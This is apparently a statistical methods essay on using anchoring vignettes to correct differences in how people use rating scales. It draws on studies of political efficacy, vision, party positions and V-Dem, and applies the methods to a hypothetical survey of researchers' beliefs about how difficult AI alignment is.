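The two groups hold the same beliefs, and 23% of each believe alignment is harder than the vignette describes, but pessimists look much more pessimistic after the recode. The error comes from treating a C of 2 as a definite position between 1 and 3. The answers show only that between 0% and 31% of optimists, and between 16% and 100% of pessimists, believe alignment is harder than the vignette describes. These intervals overlap, so a careful analyst would not report a difference.

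More answer categories reduce this problem, because fewer people will give the target and a vignette the same answer. A scale from 0 to 10 would suit the recode better than AI Impacts' five answers, provided respondents used the extra categories consistently. Differences found on a five-answer scale are safer to rely on if they remain when the analyst counts only respondents who placed alignment strictly above or below a given vignette.

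### Analysing respondents who have a range

*Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) develops further tools for analysing vignette data and choosing vignettes. Wand and colleagues describe four ways to construct a distribution of C when some respondents have a range of C values instead of a single value.

The easiest way to handle respondents whose recoded ratings are ranges is to leave them out. This is safe only if they resemble a random sample of the other respondents, which seems unlikely in a survey about alignment. People who answer "much harder" to nearly everything will often have ranges, and if many of them are pessimists, leaving them out would remove pessimists from the comparison.

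In 2004, King and colleagues instead divided each such person equally among the possible values. Dev would count as a third of a person at each of 4, 5 and 6, and Eli as a quarter of a person at each value from 2 to 5. King later called this "wrong, but simple". The answers give no reason to think the possible values are equally likely, and the more ranges there are, the flatter the distribution tends to look.

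King and Wand's *censored ordered probit* uses information about the respondents, such as their age and education. It supposes that behind C there is an unobserved continuous variable, C*, which is normally distributed around a mean that depends on those characteristics. Thresholds τ₁, τ₂ and so on divide C* into the values of C. They are the same for everyone and are separate from the respondents' own cut-points. A respondent with the single value c has a C* between τ_(c−1) and τ_c. One with a range from m to n has a C* somewhere between τ_(m−1) and τ_n. After fitting the model to everybody, the analyst divides each person with a range in proportion to the model's probabilities:

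share given to value j = Pr(C = j) / Pr(C is between m and n).

Suppose the model gives people with Dev's characteristics a 10% chance of a C of 4, a 30% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 6. Dev then counts as 0.2 of a person at 4, 0.6 at 5 and 0.2 at 6. Respondents with single values keep them, so a poor model can have only a limited effect on the results if few respondents have ranges. But the recode now depends on a model, at least for people like Dev and Eli.

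The last option is a deliberate worst case. The analyst moves everyone with the same range to one value, chosen to bunch respondents together as much as possible. Dev and Eli would both go to 5, where Ana and Cara already are. The table below shows the distribution of the five respondents under the three treatments that can be calculated by hand.

| Treatment of ranges | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 4 | C = 5 | C = 6 |
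|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 0% | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Divide equally | 5% | 25% | 12% | 52% | 7% |
| Bunch together | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The choice can matter in large surveys too. Wand and colleagues analyse 3,500 people's ratings of how free they are to express themselves without fear of government reprisal. With four vignettes, 1,013 of them had a range. The share with a C of 7 was 16% to 18% under the first three treatments, but 31% when the analysts bunched people together. If a difference between optimists and pessimists appeared under only one treatment, the analyst's choice might be producing it.

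### Choosing vignettes by entropy

A vignette is useful if it separates respondents. If everybody thinks alignment is harder than the problem in a vignette, that vignette adds almost nothing. King and Wand measure the separation by the *entropy* of the distribution of C:

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j,

where p_j is the share of respondents with value j, and a value that nobody has contributes zero. H is 0 if all respondents have the same C and reaches its maximum, ln(2J + 1), if they are spread equally over all the values. For the five respondents above, bunching leaves 20% at 3 and 80% at 5. The entropy is then −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8), or 0.50, against a maximum of ln 7, or 1.95.

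This figure is called the *minimum entropy* because bunching makes the distribution as uneven as the ranges permit. It is lower for sets of vignettes that produce many or wide ranges. Wand and colleagues suggest computing it for every possible set of a given size and choosing the set with the highest value. When they wrote, how to use entropy to decide the number of vignettes was still being researched, but they would not prefer a larger set if its minimum entropy was lower than a smaller set's.

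Their data on political freedom show how much the choice can matter. Four of their six vignettes describe these people:

- Kay often criticises the government in newspapers and sees little risk in it.
- Michael voices his criticism openly, although he knows that others frown on it.
- Bob writes to newspapers but hides his name.
- Sonny never says a word about the government, even at home.

Wand and colleagues had expected respondents to rate Kay as the freest, but only 24% rated her as freer than Michael. Another 32% rated him as freer, and 44% gave them the same answer.

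With all four vignettes, the minimum entropy was 1.90 and 1,013 people had ranges. Dropping Michael lowered the entropy only to 1.85 and cut the number of ranges to 532. Dropping Sonny instead lowered it to 1.52 and left 774 ranges. Michael and Kay were so close that one of them was largely redundant, while Sonny separated people at the repressive end of the scale.

A team planning an alignment survey could do the same in a pilot by testing more vignettes than it needed and keeping the set that best separated the respondents. King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes, but in their experience the first two or three provided much of the benefit if they were close to respondents' target ratings. Each vignette requires more ratings here than it would with a statistical model of cut-points, because the recode works only for people who have rated the vignettes themselves.

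High entropy is not evidence that the assumptions hold. If optimists and pessimists understand a vignette differently, that difference could itself spread respondents widely over C and raise the entropy. The team would also have to check that respondents understood the vignettes in the same way.

### Political efficacy in China and Mexico

King and colleagues' main demonstration of the recode concerns political efficacy, which they measured with the question about having a say in government. They surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones, finishing in June 2002. The surveys were pretests for larger ones run for the World Health Organization. They chose provinces that were roughly representative of each country but warn that the results apply only to the people surveyed.

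All five vignettes described someone without clean drinking water. From most to least efficacious, as King and colleagues intended them:

- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems likely to win.
- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties.
- Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition, because the government is certain to win.
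- Toshiro's local leaders could act but have put industrial development first.
- Moses cannot vote, thinks that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported more say in government than Mexican respondents did. The recode, which ran from 1 to 11 because there were five vignettes, reversed the order. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents scored 1, meaning they rated their own say below that of Moses, the vignette character with the least say.

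King and colleagues also compared the countries while holding age, sex and education constant. They first used an ordinary ordered probit, a standard model for ordered answers that assumes everyone has the same cut-points. The coefficient for being in China was 0.670, with a standard error of 0.082, which is a large difference in favour of China because the underlying scale has a standard deviation of 1. When they used the vignettes to let cut-points vary with respondents' characteristics, the coefficient became −0.364, with a standard error of 0.090. Chinese respondents seem to have had lower cut-points throughout, so a small amount of influence was enough for them to answer "little say" or "some say". The coefficient for education was 0.020 in both analyses, which suggests that the correction did not change every result.

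The 40% figure is impressive because these respondents placed themselves strictly below Moses, so it doesn't depend on what a tie means. However, the contrast with Mexico at that point of the scale is less clear than it looks. Anyone who said that Moses had "no say at all" could not choose a lower answer for themselves, and so could not receive a C of 1. Mexicans were more likely to be in this position because their lowest cut-point was higher. The model's estimate is better evidence about the difference between the countries because it doesn't assume that two things given the same answer are at the same level, though it depends on more assumptions overall.

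King and colleagues acknowledge that they had no gold standard to confirm the corrected order, and *Anchoring Vignettes* also says that no direct test of political efficacy exists. They rely instead on what was known about the two countries. Mexican voters had recently removed a long-ruling party in an election widely regarded as free and fair, and power had changed hands peacefully, while nothing similar had happened in China.

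This makes the corrected order much more plausible than the raw one, at least for influence through elections. It is weaker evidence about influence in general, because a Chinese respondent could have been thinking of personal connections or approaches to local officials when rating herself. King and colleagues say that they measure only the concept defined by their vignettes, which is at best one dimension of political efficacy. A survey team that reversed the order of optimists and pessimists on alignment would have even less evidence for the corrected order, because it would have nothing comparable to political history from which to infer which group really believes alignment is harder.

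## Estimating cut-points with a statistical model

The recode works only for people who have rated the vignettes, and a single misjudged vignette can leave a respondent like Eli with a wide range instead of one value. King and colleagues developed a statistical model that allows for such errors and doesn't require everyone to rate the vignettes. It estimates the cut-points of different kinds of respondents and uses them to interpret the target ratings. But the analyst has to assume how beliefs and errors are distributed and which characteristics predict cut-points.

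The model extends the ordered probit. *Specification and testing of hierarchical ordered response models with anchoring vignettes* (Greene, Harris and colleagues, 2020) uses the name hierarchical ordered probit (HOPIT) for a version whose cut-points depend on respondents' characteristics. Adding vignettes makes it a compound hierarchical ordered probit (CHOPIT).

### The equations

Let P_i be 1 if respondent i is a pessimist and 0 if the respondent is an optimist, judging by a stated probability of catastrophe. The respondent's believed difficulty is

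d_i = βP_i.

The survey team wants to estimate β, the average difference in belief between pessimists and optimists. Believed difficulty has no natural zero, so the equation omits the constant, which sets the optimists' average to 0. The equation can also include other characteristics, such as age, each with its own coefficient.

Respondents perceive the difficulty of alignment with some error:

r_i = d_i + ε_i, where ε_i has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

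If a survey has several target questions about the same thing, King and colleagues add a term for lasting differences between people with the same characteristics. With only one target question, the model can't separate these differences from momentary error, so ε_i covers both, and β is in units of their combined standard deviation.

The respondent then turns r_i into one of five answers:

y_i = k if r_i lies between c_(i,k−1) and c_(i,k).

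The cut-points have a subscript i because they may differ between respondents. The lowest is

c_(i,1) = a₁ + b₁P_i,

and each of the other three lies some distance above the one before:

c_(i,k) = c_(i,k−1) + exp(a_k + b_k P_i), for k = 2, 3 and 4.

The exponential function is always positive, which keeps the cut-points in order. The b terms represent differential scale use. If b₁ is 0.5 and the other b terms are 0, all four of the pessimists' cut-points are 0.5 higher than the optimists'. If b₂ is −0.69, the distance between the pessimists' first two cut-points is half as large as the optimists', because exp(−0.69) is about 0.5.

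The vignettes have similar equations. Respondent i perceives the difficulty in vignette j as

v_ij = θ_j + u_ij, where u_ij has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ,

and gives the rating

z_ij = k if v_ij lies between c_(i,k−1) and c_(i,k).

Vignette equivalence means that θ_j, the level of difficulty in the vignette, is the same for everyone, so it has no subscript i. Response consistency means that each person uses the same cut-points for the target and the vignettes, so the same a and b terms determine the cut-points for both sets of ratings. The analyst fits all the equations together, choosing the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

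The error u_ij can explain many reversals even if respondents agree about the vignettes. In the political efficacy study, the estimates imply that respondents would perceive Alison, the character with the most influence, as having less influence than Moses, the character with the least, about 28% of the time.

### Why the ratings need an anchor

Even with the model, target ratings alone can't separate a group's beliefs from its cut-points. The share of pessimists who give answer k or lower is Φ(c_k − β), where c_k is their k-th cut-point, so adding 0.3 to β and to all four cut-points leaves every share unchanged. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2007) point out in *Vignettes and Self-reports of Work Disability in the US and The Netherlands* that, in their version of the model, ratings alone identify only the difference between a characteristic's effect on the level and its effect on the first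 cut-point.

A vignette removes this freedom. In the earlier example, 31% of each group called alignment "hard", although the pessimists' average belief was 0.5 higher, because their cut-point was 1.0 rather than 0.5. Suppose both groups now rate a vignette with a difficulty of 0.75, and perceive it with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is known to be 1. Then 60% of optimists and 40% of pessimists call the vignette "hard". These shares imply that the vignette is 0.25 above the optimists' cut-point and 0.25 below the pessimists', so the pessimists' cut-point must be 0.5 higher. Since equal shares of the two groups still call alignment "hard", the pessimists' average belief must also be 0.5 higher.

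Greene and colleagues describe another way to identify the model, using a variable that affects cut-points but not the level itself. Such a variable is often hard to justify. For alignment, it would have to predict how strictly researchers use the word "hard" but be unrelated to how difficult they believe alignment is, and there is no obvious candidate.

Any anchor fixes the scale, even a bad one. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five test questions, two of which work differently for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If an analyst mistakenly uses the question with the 0.8 difference as the anchor, the group's estimated average on the measured trait rises by 0.8 and the three sound questions appear faulty. The mistaken model fits the answers exactly as well as the correct one, so a good fit can't establish that a vignette means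 the same thing to optimists and pessimists.

### A simplified case with two vignettes

King and colleagues show how the correction works in a simpler model, in which answers are continuous and respondents make no errors. Each respondent shifts and stretches the scale in their own way:

y_i = s_i + t_i d_i, z_i1 = s_i + t_i θ₁ and z_i2 = s_i + t_i θ₂.

Here s_i is the shift and t_i the stretch. The units of difficulty are arbitrary, so the analyst can set θ₁ to 0 and θ₂ to 1. The rating of the first vignette is then s_i, and the difference between the two vignette ratings is t_i. Solving for believed difficulty gives

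d_i = (y_i − z_i1) / (z_i2 − z_i1).

Three hypothetical researchers rate alignment and two vignettes from 0 to 100:

| Researcher | Alignment | First vignette | Second vignette | Believed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 70 | 20 | 60 | 50/40 = 1.25 |
| Goran | 80 | 50 | 90 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Hana | 70 | 45 | 65 | 25/20 = 1.25 |

Goran gives alignment the highest difficulty rating of the three raters, but he believes it is easier than the other two believe it is. He places it between the two vignettes, while Farah and Hana place it above both. Farah and Hana hold the same belief even though Hana's ratings are much closer together.

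The formula is sensitive to error, especially when the two vignettes have similar ratings. If Hana had rated the second vignette 55 instead of 65, her believed difficulty would have doubled to 2.5, and if she had given both vignettes the same rating, her believed difficulty would have been undefined. The full model avoids this by estimating cut-points from many people's ratings at once.

### Vision in China and Slovakia

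King and colleagues tested the model on eyesight, for which they had an independent measure to check the results against. They used World Health Organization surveys of 9,484 people in China, completed in February 2001, and 1,183 people in Slovakia, completed in December 2000. Respondents rated how much difficulty they had had in the last 30 days recognising a person they knew across the road, about 20 metres away, choosing one of five answers from "none" to "extreme/cannot do".

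A randomly chosen half of the respondents also rated vignettes. One of the eight described Angela, who needs glasses to read newsprint but can recognise faces from 10 metres. A random half took the Snellen eye chart test, in which people say which way rows of ever smaller Es are facing. King and colleagues express the result as the distance at which someone with normal vision would see as well as the respondent does at 6 metres, so a higher number means worse eyesight. The other two measures in the table also rise as vision gets worse, but on a different scale.

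| Measure of poor vision | Slovakia | China | Slovakia minus China (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye chart | 8.006 | 10.780 | −2.774 (0.452) |
| Ordinary ordered probit | 0.660 | 0.673 | −0.013 (0.053) |
| Model with vignettes | 0.286 | 0.749 | −0.463 (0.053) |

The eye chart showed that Chinese respondents had considerably worse vision than Slovak respondents. King and colleagues had expected this, partly because glasses were less available in China. The ordinary ordered probit found almost no difference. After the vignette correction, the difference was in the same direction as on the eye chart and nearly nine times its standard error. King and colleagues conclude that Slovaks had higher standards for their own vision and so reported problems more readily. *Anchoring Vignettes* describes the uncorrected ratings as showing the opposite of the eye chart, but the published estimate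 is close to zero.

This is stronger evidence than the political efficacy study, where the only check was what people knew about the two countries' politics. It is still one comparison between two countries, and it confirms the direction of the correction but not its size. Vision also suits the method well, because recognising a face at a given distance means much the same thing everywhere, whereas alignment difficulty is more abstract.

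King and colleagues also tested the estimation method on simulated data. They generated 1,000 data sets of 2,000 respondents in which the level and the first cut-point were both 1 unit higher in one country. The ordinary ordered probit found no difference between the countries, whereas the estimates from the model with vignettes averaged almost exactly 1. Because the simulated respondents were designed to meet the method's assumptions, this shows that the method works when those assumptions are true.

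### Thirteen parameters for an alignment survey

Consider a survey with one question about alignment difficulty, five possible answers, three vignettes and one variable that separates optimists from pessimists. If the error has the same standard deviation for every vignette, the model has 13 parameters:

| What the model estimates | Symbols | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average belief between the groups | β | 1 |
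| Four cut-points for each group | a₁ to a₄, b₁ to b₄ | 8 |
| Difficulty of the three vignettes | θ₁ to θ₃ | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the vignette error | σ | 1 |

Greene and colleagues' general formula gives 15 parameters because it allows a separate error for each vignette. Separate errors may be sensible if one vignette is much vaguer than the others. Each further characteristic adds five parameters, one for its effect on belief and four for its effects on cut-points. A team that also accounted for age, workplace and experience, with one variable for each, would have 28.

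The team could reduce the number of parameters by combining answers. With three categories instead of five, the basic model has nine. In their study of self-reported pain, Greene and colleagues combined "severe" and "extreme" because few people chose "extreme". A survey of alignment difficulty could have the same problem at the other end of the scale, since only 3% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 answered "much easier". In a sample of 100, that would be about three people, too few to estimate either group's lowest cut-point.

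The vignettes should be close to the cut-points the team wants to compare. According to King and colleagues, the best vignette for comparing two groups has a difficulty between their cut-points, such as 0.75 in the example above.

### How many respondents the comparison needs

No published power calculation for this comparison appears to exist, so the one below is only illustrative. It starts from the standard error of 0.090 for the corrected difference between 430 Chinese and 551 Mexican respondents in the political efficacy study. It assumes that the standard error is proportional to √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and that there are as many optimists as pessimists. The last two columns give the chance that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect a true β of 0.2 or 0.5.

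| Respondents | Standard error of β | Chance of detecting 0.2 | Chance of detecting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 11% | 43% |
| 250 | 0.18 | 20% | 81% |
| 1,274 | 0.08 | 72% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 97% | over 99% |

If a pessimist and an optimist are each chosen at random, the pessimist believes alignment is harder in 56% of pairs when the difference is 0.2, compared with 64% in the earlier example, where the difference was 0.5.

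A survey of 100 alignment researchers would probably miss a difference of 0.5. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8. If 80 respondents were pessimists and 20 were optimists, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 would fall from 43% to 30%. The survey could still be a useful pilot, for instance to check whether respondents put the vignettes in the intended order.

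These figures may also be too favourable, because the political efficacy study had five vignettes rather than three. Greene and colleagues' pain study used one vignette for its main estimates. Scaling its standard error for gender to a sample of 100 gives 0.38, which implies a 27% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5. The study's gender estimate controlled for grip strength, which is related to gender, so it may be less precise than a simple comparison of two groups.

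More vignettes would not make up for a lack of respondents. In the political efficacy study, the ordinary ordered probit, with no correction, had a standard error of 0.082, so most of the uncertainty came from the target ratings. In the pain study, the correction raised the standard error more, from 0.049 to 0.061 for gender.

A survey of AI authors would do much better. The third row of the table matches the number of people who answered AI Impacts' difficulty question in 2023. The survey would have to ask the same people both the difficulty question and the catastrophe question, because two separate random subsets might overlap very little. With several thousand answers to both, it could detect fairly small differences or compare optimists and pessimists within subfields.

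A large sample also makes it easier to check the assumptions. Greene and colleagues simulated a test of vignette equivalence with 250 respondents and two vignettes. The test detected the largest violation they tried in only 42% of samples. A team with 100 respondents would therefore learn little from passing this test.

### Giving vignettes to a random subsample

The model estimates cut-points for kinds of people rather than for each person, so researchers can apply them to respondents who never saw a vignette. King and colleagues suggest four vignettes, each given to a random quarter of the sample, which adds only one question per person. If AI Impacts had done this with its difficulty question in 2023, each vignette would have received about 320 ratings. *Anchoring Vignettes* describes this four-vignette design as an optimistic guess at what may be enough, provided the researchers know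 roughly where the target ratings will fall and have data on respondent characteristics that predict cut-points well.

Fewer vignette ratings make the cut-points less precise. If the errors in the two parts of the political efficacy study were independent, giving all five vignettes to only a quarter of the respondents would have raised the standard error of the corrected difference from 0.090 to about 0.11. This rough calculation suggests that the loss of precision would be acceptable in a large survey but not in a survey of 100 people.

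Kapteyn and colleagues extended the idea when they compared work disability in the United States and the Netherlands. Their largest sample, of 15,740 Americans, had no vignettes. They estimated American cut-points from a separate internet panel of 672 people and Dutch cut-points from a panel of 1,977. Without a correction, the estimated rate of self-reported work disability among people aged 51 to 64 was 22.7% in the United States and 35.8% in the Netherlands. When they applied American cut-points to both countries, the Dutch rate fell to 28.3%, so differences in cut-points explained more than half of the gap.

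Borrowing cut-points from another sample is riskier than estimating them from a random subsample, because people with the same recorded characteristics may use the scale differently in the two samples. This risk seemed smaller in Kapteyn and colleagues' study because Dutch respondents who already had internet access rated the vignettes much like those who did not. A team could estimate cut-points from a large survey of AI authors and apply them to a small survey of alignment researchers. But it would have to assume that an AI author and an alignment researcher who give the same probability of catastrophe mean the same thing by "harder", which is doubtful.

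### Cut-point differences that the covariates miss

In the basic model, respondents with the same characteristics have the same cut-points. If the only characteristic is whether someone is an optimist or a pessimist, two pessimists who both answer "harder" get the same estimate of believed difficulty, even if one uses the word more strictly than the other. The model also cannot correct a comparison between university and company researchers unless it uses workplace to predict cut-points.

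The effect on the comparison between optimists and pessimists is milder. Individual differences in cut-points that are unrelated to optimism become part of the error. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) explains that whether an ordered probit counts such differences as part of the cut-points or part of the error is a matter of normalisation. These differences still make β smaller, because β is measured in standard deviations of the total error. If cut-points shift from person to person with a standard deviation of 1, a true difference of 0.5 becomes 0.35.

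King and colleagues suggest a check for characteristics missing from the model. Among people with the same characteristics, target ratings and vignette ratings should be unrelated. A remaining relationship can be a sign of individual cut-points, since a strict respondent will tend to give low ratings to everything. For alignment, such a relationship would be ambiguous, because a respondent who thinks alignment is very hard may also see more difficulty in the vignettes, which would violate vignette equivalence.

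Kapteyn and colleagues added a term to the first cut-point that varies from person to person. Since the other cut-points build on the first, the term moves all of them up or down together. Estimating it requires several ratings from the same person, and each of their panel members rated 15 vignettes. They found clear evidence of individual differences. The term's standard deviation was 3.62, on a scale where unexplained differences in work disability had a standard deviation of 10. Yet leaving the term out hardly changed the comparison between the countries.

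The choice of vignettes mattered far more. Differences in cut-points explained nearly all of the gap between the countries when the model used only the vignettes about emotional problems, but less than a quarter when it used only those about heart disease. An alignment survey might get similarly different corrections from vignettes about chatbots that ignore instructions and vignettes about systems that seek power. That would be a reason to report the correction separately for each kind of vignette.

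A single term per respondent can't describe a habit of choosing extreme answers, which moves the lowest and highest cut-points in opposite directions. Letting every cut-point vary is difficult because they have to stay in order. *Ordinal regression for meta-analysis of test accuracy* (2025) handles this for cut-points that differ between medical studies by converting them into category probabilities. These vary between studies around a common average, following a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of proportions that add up to 1. An analyst could try the same with respondents in place of studies. But a respondent who rates alignment and three vignettes gives only four ratings, so that person's estimated cut-points would depend heavily on the average.

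The basic model appears to be too simple for health ratings. In *Testing the specifications of parametric models using anchoring vignettes*, Van Soest and Vonkova compared where target ratings fell among the vignette ratings with where fitted models predicted they would fall. The test rejected the standard CHOPIT model in all six areas of health they examined, though an extended version did better. An alignment survey could run the same check if at least some respondents rated both alignment and the vignettes. If the model predicted that 20% of pessimists would rate alignment above every vignette but 40% did, the analyst should not rely on its estimate of β.

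## Expert surveys in which everyone rates the same object

In the vision study, respondents rated their own eyesight, which differed from person to person. Researchers who rate the difficulty of alignment are all rating the same problem, so its actual difficulty is the same for every respondent.

The statistical model applies to both kinds of survey, but the corrected number means something different. Let D be the actual difficulty of alignment and b_i the amount by which respondent i's belief departs from it, so that

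d_i = D + b_i.

Vignettes help estimate how d_i differs between respondents, but they cannot separate D from b_i. If alignment were two points harder and everyone underestimated its difficulty by two more points, the ratings would stay the same.

Correcting the ratings therefore makes respondents' beliefs comparable, but not more accurate. If a correction widened the gap between pessimists and optimists, it would show that they disagree more than their raw answers suggest, but not who is right. The average corrected rating will be close to D only if respondents' mistakes roughly cancel out. Mistakes that most researchers share, perhaps because they have all worked with the same generation of models, would remain in the average.

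Political scientists have long used surveys in which many people rate the same candidates, parties or countries. These are closer to an alignment survey than health surveys are. But the researchers usually want to learn about the party or country, so they try to remove disagreement among the raters, whereas an alignment survey would try to measure it.

### Presidential candidates as anchors

Aldrich and McKelvey (1977), in *A Method of Scaling*, used surveys from 1968 and 1972 in which American voters placed presidential candidates on seven-point scales for issues such as the Vietnam War. They assumed that each candidate has a true position, the same for all voters. Voters perceive it with random error, and then shift and stretch the scale in their own way when they answer. In symbols,

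α_i + β_i y_ij = x_j + u_ij,

where y_ij is the place that voter i gives candidate j, x_j is the candidate's true position and u_ij is random error. The terms α_i and β_i convert the voter's answers to the common scale by undoing the shift and the stretch.

In *The Relationship Between the Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling Solution and the Individual Differences Problem*, Poole explains how to solve for the unknowns by finding the values that minimize the total squared error. Setting all the candidates' positions and every α and β to 0 would leave no error but would be useless, so Aldrich and McKelvey require the positions to average 0 and their squares to add up to 1. For any set of positions, an ordinary regression then gives each voter's α and β, and a standard matrix calculation finds the set of positions with the smallest total error.

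Suppose one voter places three candidates at 2, 4 and 6, and another places them at 4, 5 and 6. Both sets of answers fit the same evenly spaced positions perfectly, so the analyst would conclude that the voters agree about the candidates and use the scale differently. The second voter may really believe that the candidate at the low end is a moderate, but the equation has no term for that belief. α_i absorbs a consistent tendency to place candidates higher or lower, β_i absorbs a tendency to place them closer together or further apart, and anything else counts as random error.

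This is a reasonable simplification for someone who wants to know where the candidates stand. King and colleagues regard models of this kind as the best earlier corrections for differences in how people use a scale, but they note that a candidate may succeed in being "all things to all people". Voters who place him differently would then be honestly reporting what they perceive.

### Why the method would erase disagreement about alignment

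The method does not work if the survey has only one question, because a single position cannot be 0 and also have a square of 1. Dropping these constraints does not help. Suppose an optimist rates the difficulty of alignment 40 out of 100 and a pessimist rates it 90. An analyst who assumes that both perceive the same difficulty rules out any real disagreement, and can explain the gap by saying that the pessimist's scale sits 50 points higher. This explanation would fit perfectly whatever the two ratings were.

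Asking about more alignment problems would not solve this, because a pessimist who believed they were all harder by the same amount could give the same ratings as an optimist who uses higher ratings for the same level of difficulty.

A survey with vignettes can still give wrong results if the analyst treats alignment as another shared object. Farah, Goran and Hana, the hypothetical researchers from earlier, each rated alignment and two vignettes. The table compares each researcher's believed difficulty, calculated from the vignettes as before, with the position Aldrich and McKelvey's calculation gives alignment when it treats all three items as shared. Both columns use a scale that places the vignettes at 0 and 1.

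| Researcher | Only the vignettes are shared | Alignment is shared too |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Goran | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| Hana | 1.25 | 1.06 |

In the last column, Goran's disagreement with the other two has become error around a single position.

The remedy is to follow Aldrich and McKelvey, who also estimated each voter's own position on each issue without assuming that all voters held the same one. In an alignment survey, the vignettes should play the role of the candidates, and the alignment rating that of the voter's own position. The middle column of the table shows the result.

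The method estimates raters' own positions less accurately than the positions of the objects they rate. King and colleagues cite work by Palfrey and Poole showing that it recovers candidates' positions well but pulls voters' positions towards the average, especially those of poorly informed voters. If the same happened in an alignment survey, researchers' beliefs would look more similar than they are.

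### Party positions in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks political scientists to place the parties of their own country on several scales, including an economic scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Experts on British politics do not place Belgian parties, so one cannot tell from the raw answers whether a 4 in Britain means the same as a 4 in Belgium. In 2010 the survey team therefore added three hypothetical parties for all experts to place after the real ones. Party B wanted active regulation and steeply progressive taxes. Party A considered a safety net important but preferred spending cuts to new taxes, and Party C wanted small government and privatisation.

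Bakker, Jolly and colleagues (2014), in *The European Common Space*, used these vignettes to put 118 parties from 14 countries on one scale. Of the 224 experts who answered, more than 160 placed each vignette. The researchers used "blackbox" scaling rather than estimating cut-points. This is Poole's extension of Aldrich and McKelvey's method to surveys in which most raters have not rated most objects. It estimates a shift and a stretch for each expert, which suits an 11-point scale better than one with five worded answers.

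Nearly 89% of the experts put the vignettes in the intended order of B, A, C. In Greece, however, the average placements of A and C were equal, and Bakker and colleagues removed the country from the analysis.

The correction barely changed the order of parties in most countries, where the rank correlation between raw and corrected positions was above 0.90. The lowest correlation was 0.81. Bakker and colleagues take this as support for using the raw scores, but it is weak support for comparing countries. If all Swedish experts placed parties two points further right than British experts would, the Swedish parties would still be in the same order after correction. The vignette placements are more informative. Bakker, Edwards and colleagues examined them directly and found limited evidence that they differed between countries.

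*A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test that covers more of the world. It combines Chapel Hill surveys from Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States, and uses three new vignettes. The data cover 434 parties in 48 countries and 666 experts, after the researchers excluded 8 people who put the vignettes in the wrong order and 61 who gave too few answers. They used a Bayesian version of Aldrich and McKelvey's method, which can handle missing answers and shows how uncertain each estimate is.

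Experts in North America placed parties slightly too far left, by 17% of the standard deviation of party positions, and experts in Latin America placed them too far right, by 11%. De la Cerda and colleagues chose a version of the model in which such differences could easily appear, which makes their small size more convincing. Raw and corrected positions correlated at 0.992.

That correlation would be a poor guide to an alignment survey. It is high partly because the parties range from communists to free-market liberals, with a standard deviation of 0.81 on the corrected scale. If differences in scale use shifted each party's position at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, raw and corrected positions would still correlate at about 0.992. Researchers' beliefs about alignment difficulty may be much closer together, in which case shifts of the same size would lower the correlation more.

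AI researchers may also use a rating scale differently from one another despite their similar training. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) describes vignette surveys of Qatari citizens, an exceptionally homogeneous population, who rated their own economic well-being and political influence. Age, sex, education and social class all predicted how they used the response scale.

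### Country ratings in the Varieties of Democracy project

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) measures features of government such as judicial independence and freedom from political killings. More than 5,000 experts have contributed, according to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). The project aims for at least five experts for each country and topic, and the latest round averaged 5.1. Most experts rate only one country, but for many years.

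The answers come with descriptions. On political killings, for instance, an expert chooses 2 if they happen "occasionally" and 3 if there are "a few isolated cases". The descriptions also mention the role of the country's leaders. Experts can still draw the line between these answers in different places. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, warn that the average rating may be inaccurate for this reason and because some experts know more than others.

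*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project deals with both problems. The basic model for self-ratings predicts cut-points from characteristics such as age, but V-Dem gives each expert a separate set. It also estimates how reliable each expert is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

Ratings from five experts are too few to produce so many reliable estimates. The model therefore assumes that an expert's cut-points lie fairly close to the average for experts on the same country, and that each country's average lies fairly close to the world average. An expert who has provided little information gets cut-points near those of colleagues.

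V-Dem has used anchoring vignettes in every round since 2016. The vignettes describe imaginary countries, with no names or dates, so an expert on Chile and an expert on Nepal can rate the same case. The team tries to place each vignette near the boundary between two answers, where ratings reveal the most about cut-points. The model treats the vignettes as extra cases, with starting values spaced evenly from −1.5 to 1.5 on a scale where real countries' levels have a standard deviation of roughly 1. Experts may skip the vignettes, but the response rate among returning experts has often approached 80%. If experts disagree about the order of a question's vignettes, the team writes new ones. In 2018 it replaced about a fifth of the vignettes.

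Pemstein and colleagues give an example using expert ratings of political killings in the Netherlands. The raw ratings varied so much between experts that the confidence intervals for the Nazi occupation overlapped with those for every other period. The model clearly separated the occupation from the years before and after it. This example shows the effect of the whole model, so it does not isolate the contribution of the vignettes.

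However, the result depended on the starting assumptions. When the team used a conventional starting value of 0 for every country and year, the model pulled peacetime scores towards the middle. The Dutch score even fell in 2013–2014, the only period when all the experts agreed there had been no political killings. The published version starts from the experts' average ratings, in effect assuming that experts use the scale in the same way until the data show otherwise. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out remaining problems with comparisons between countries.

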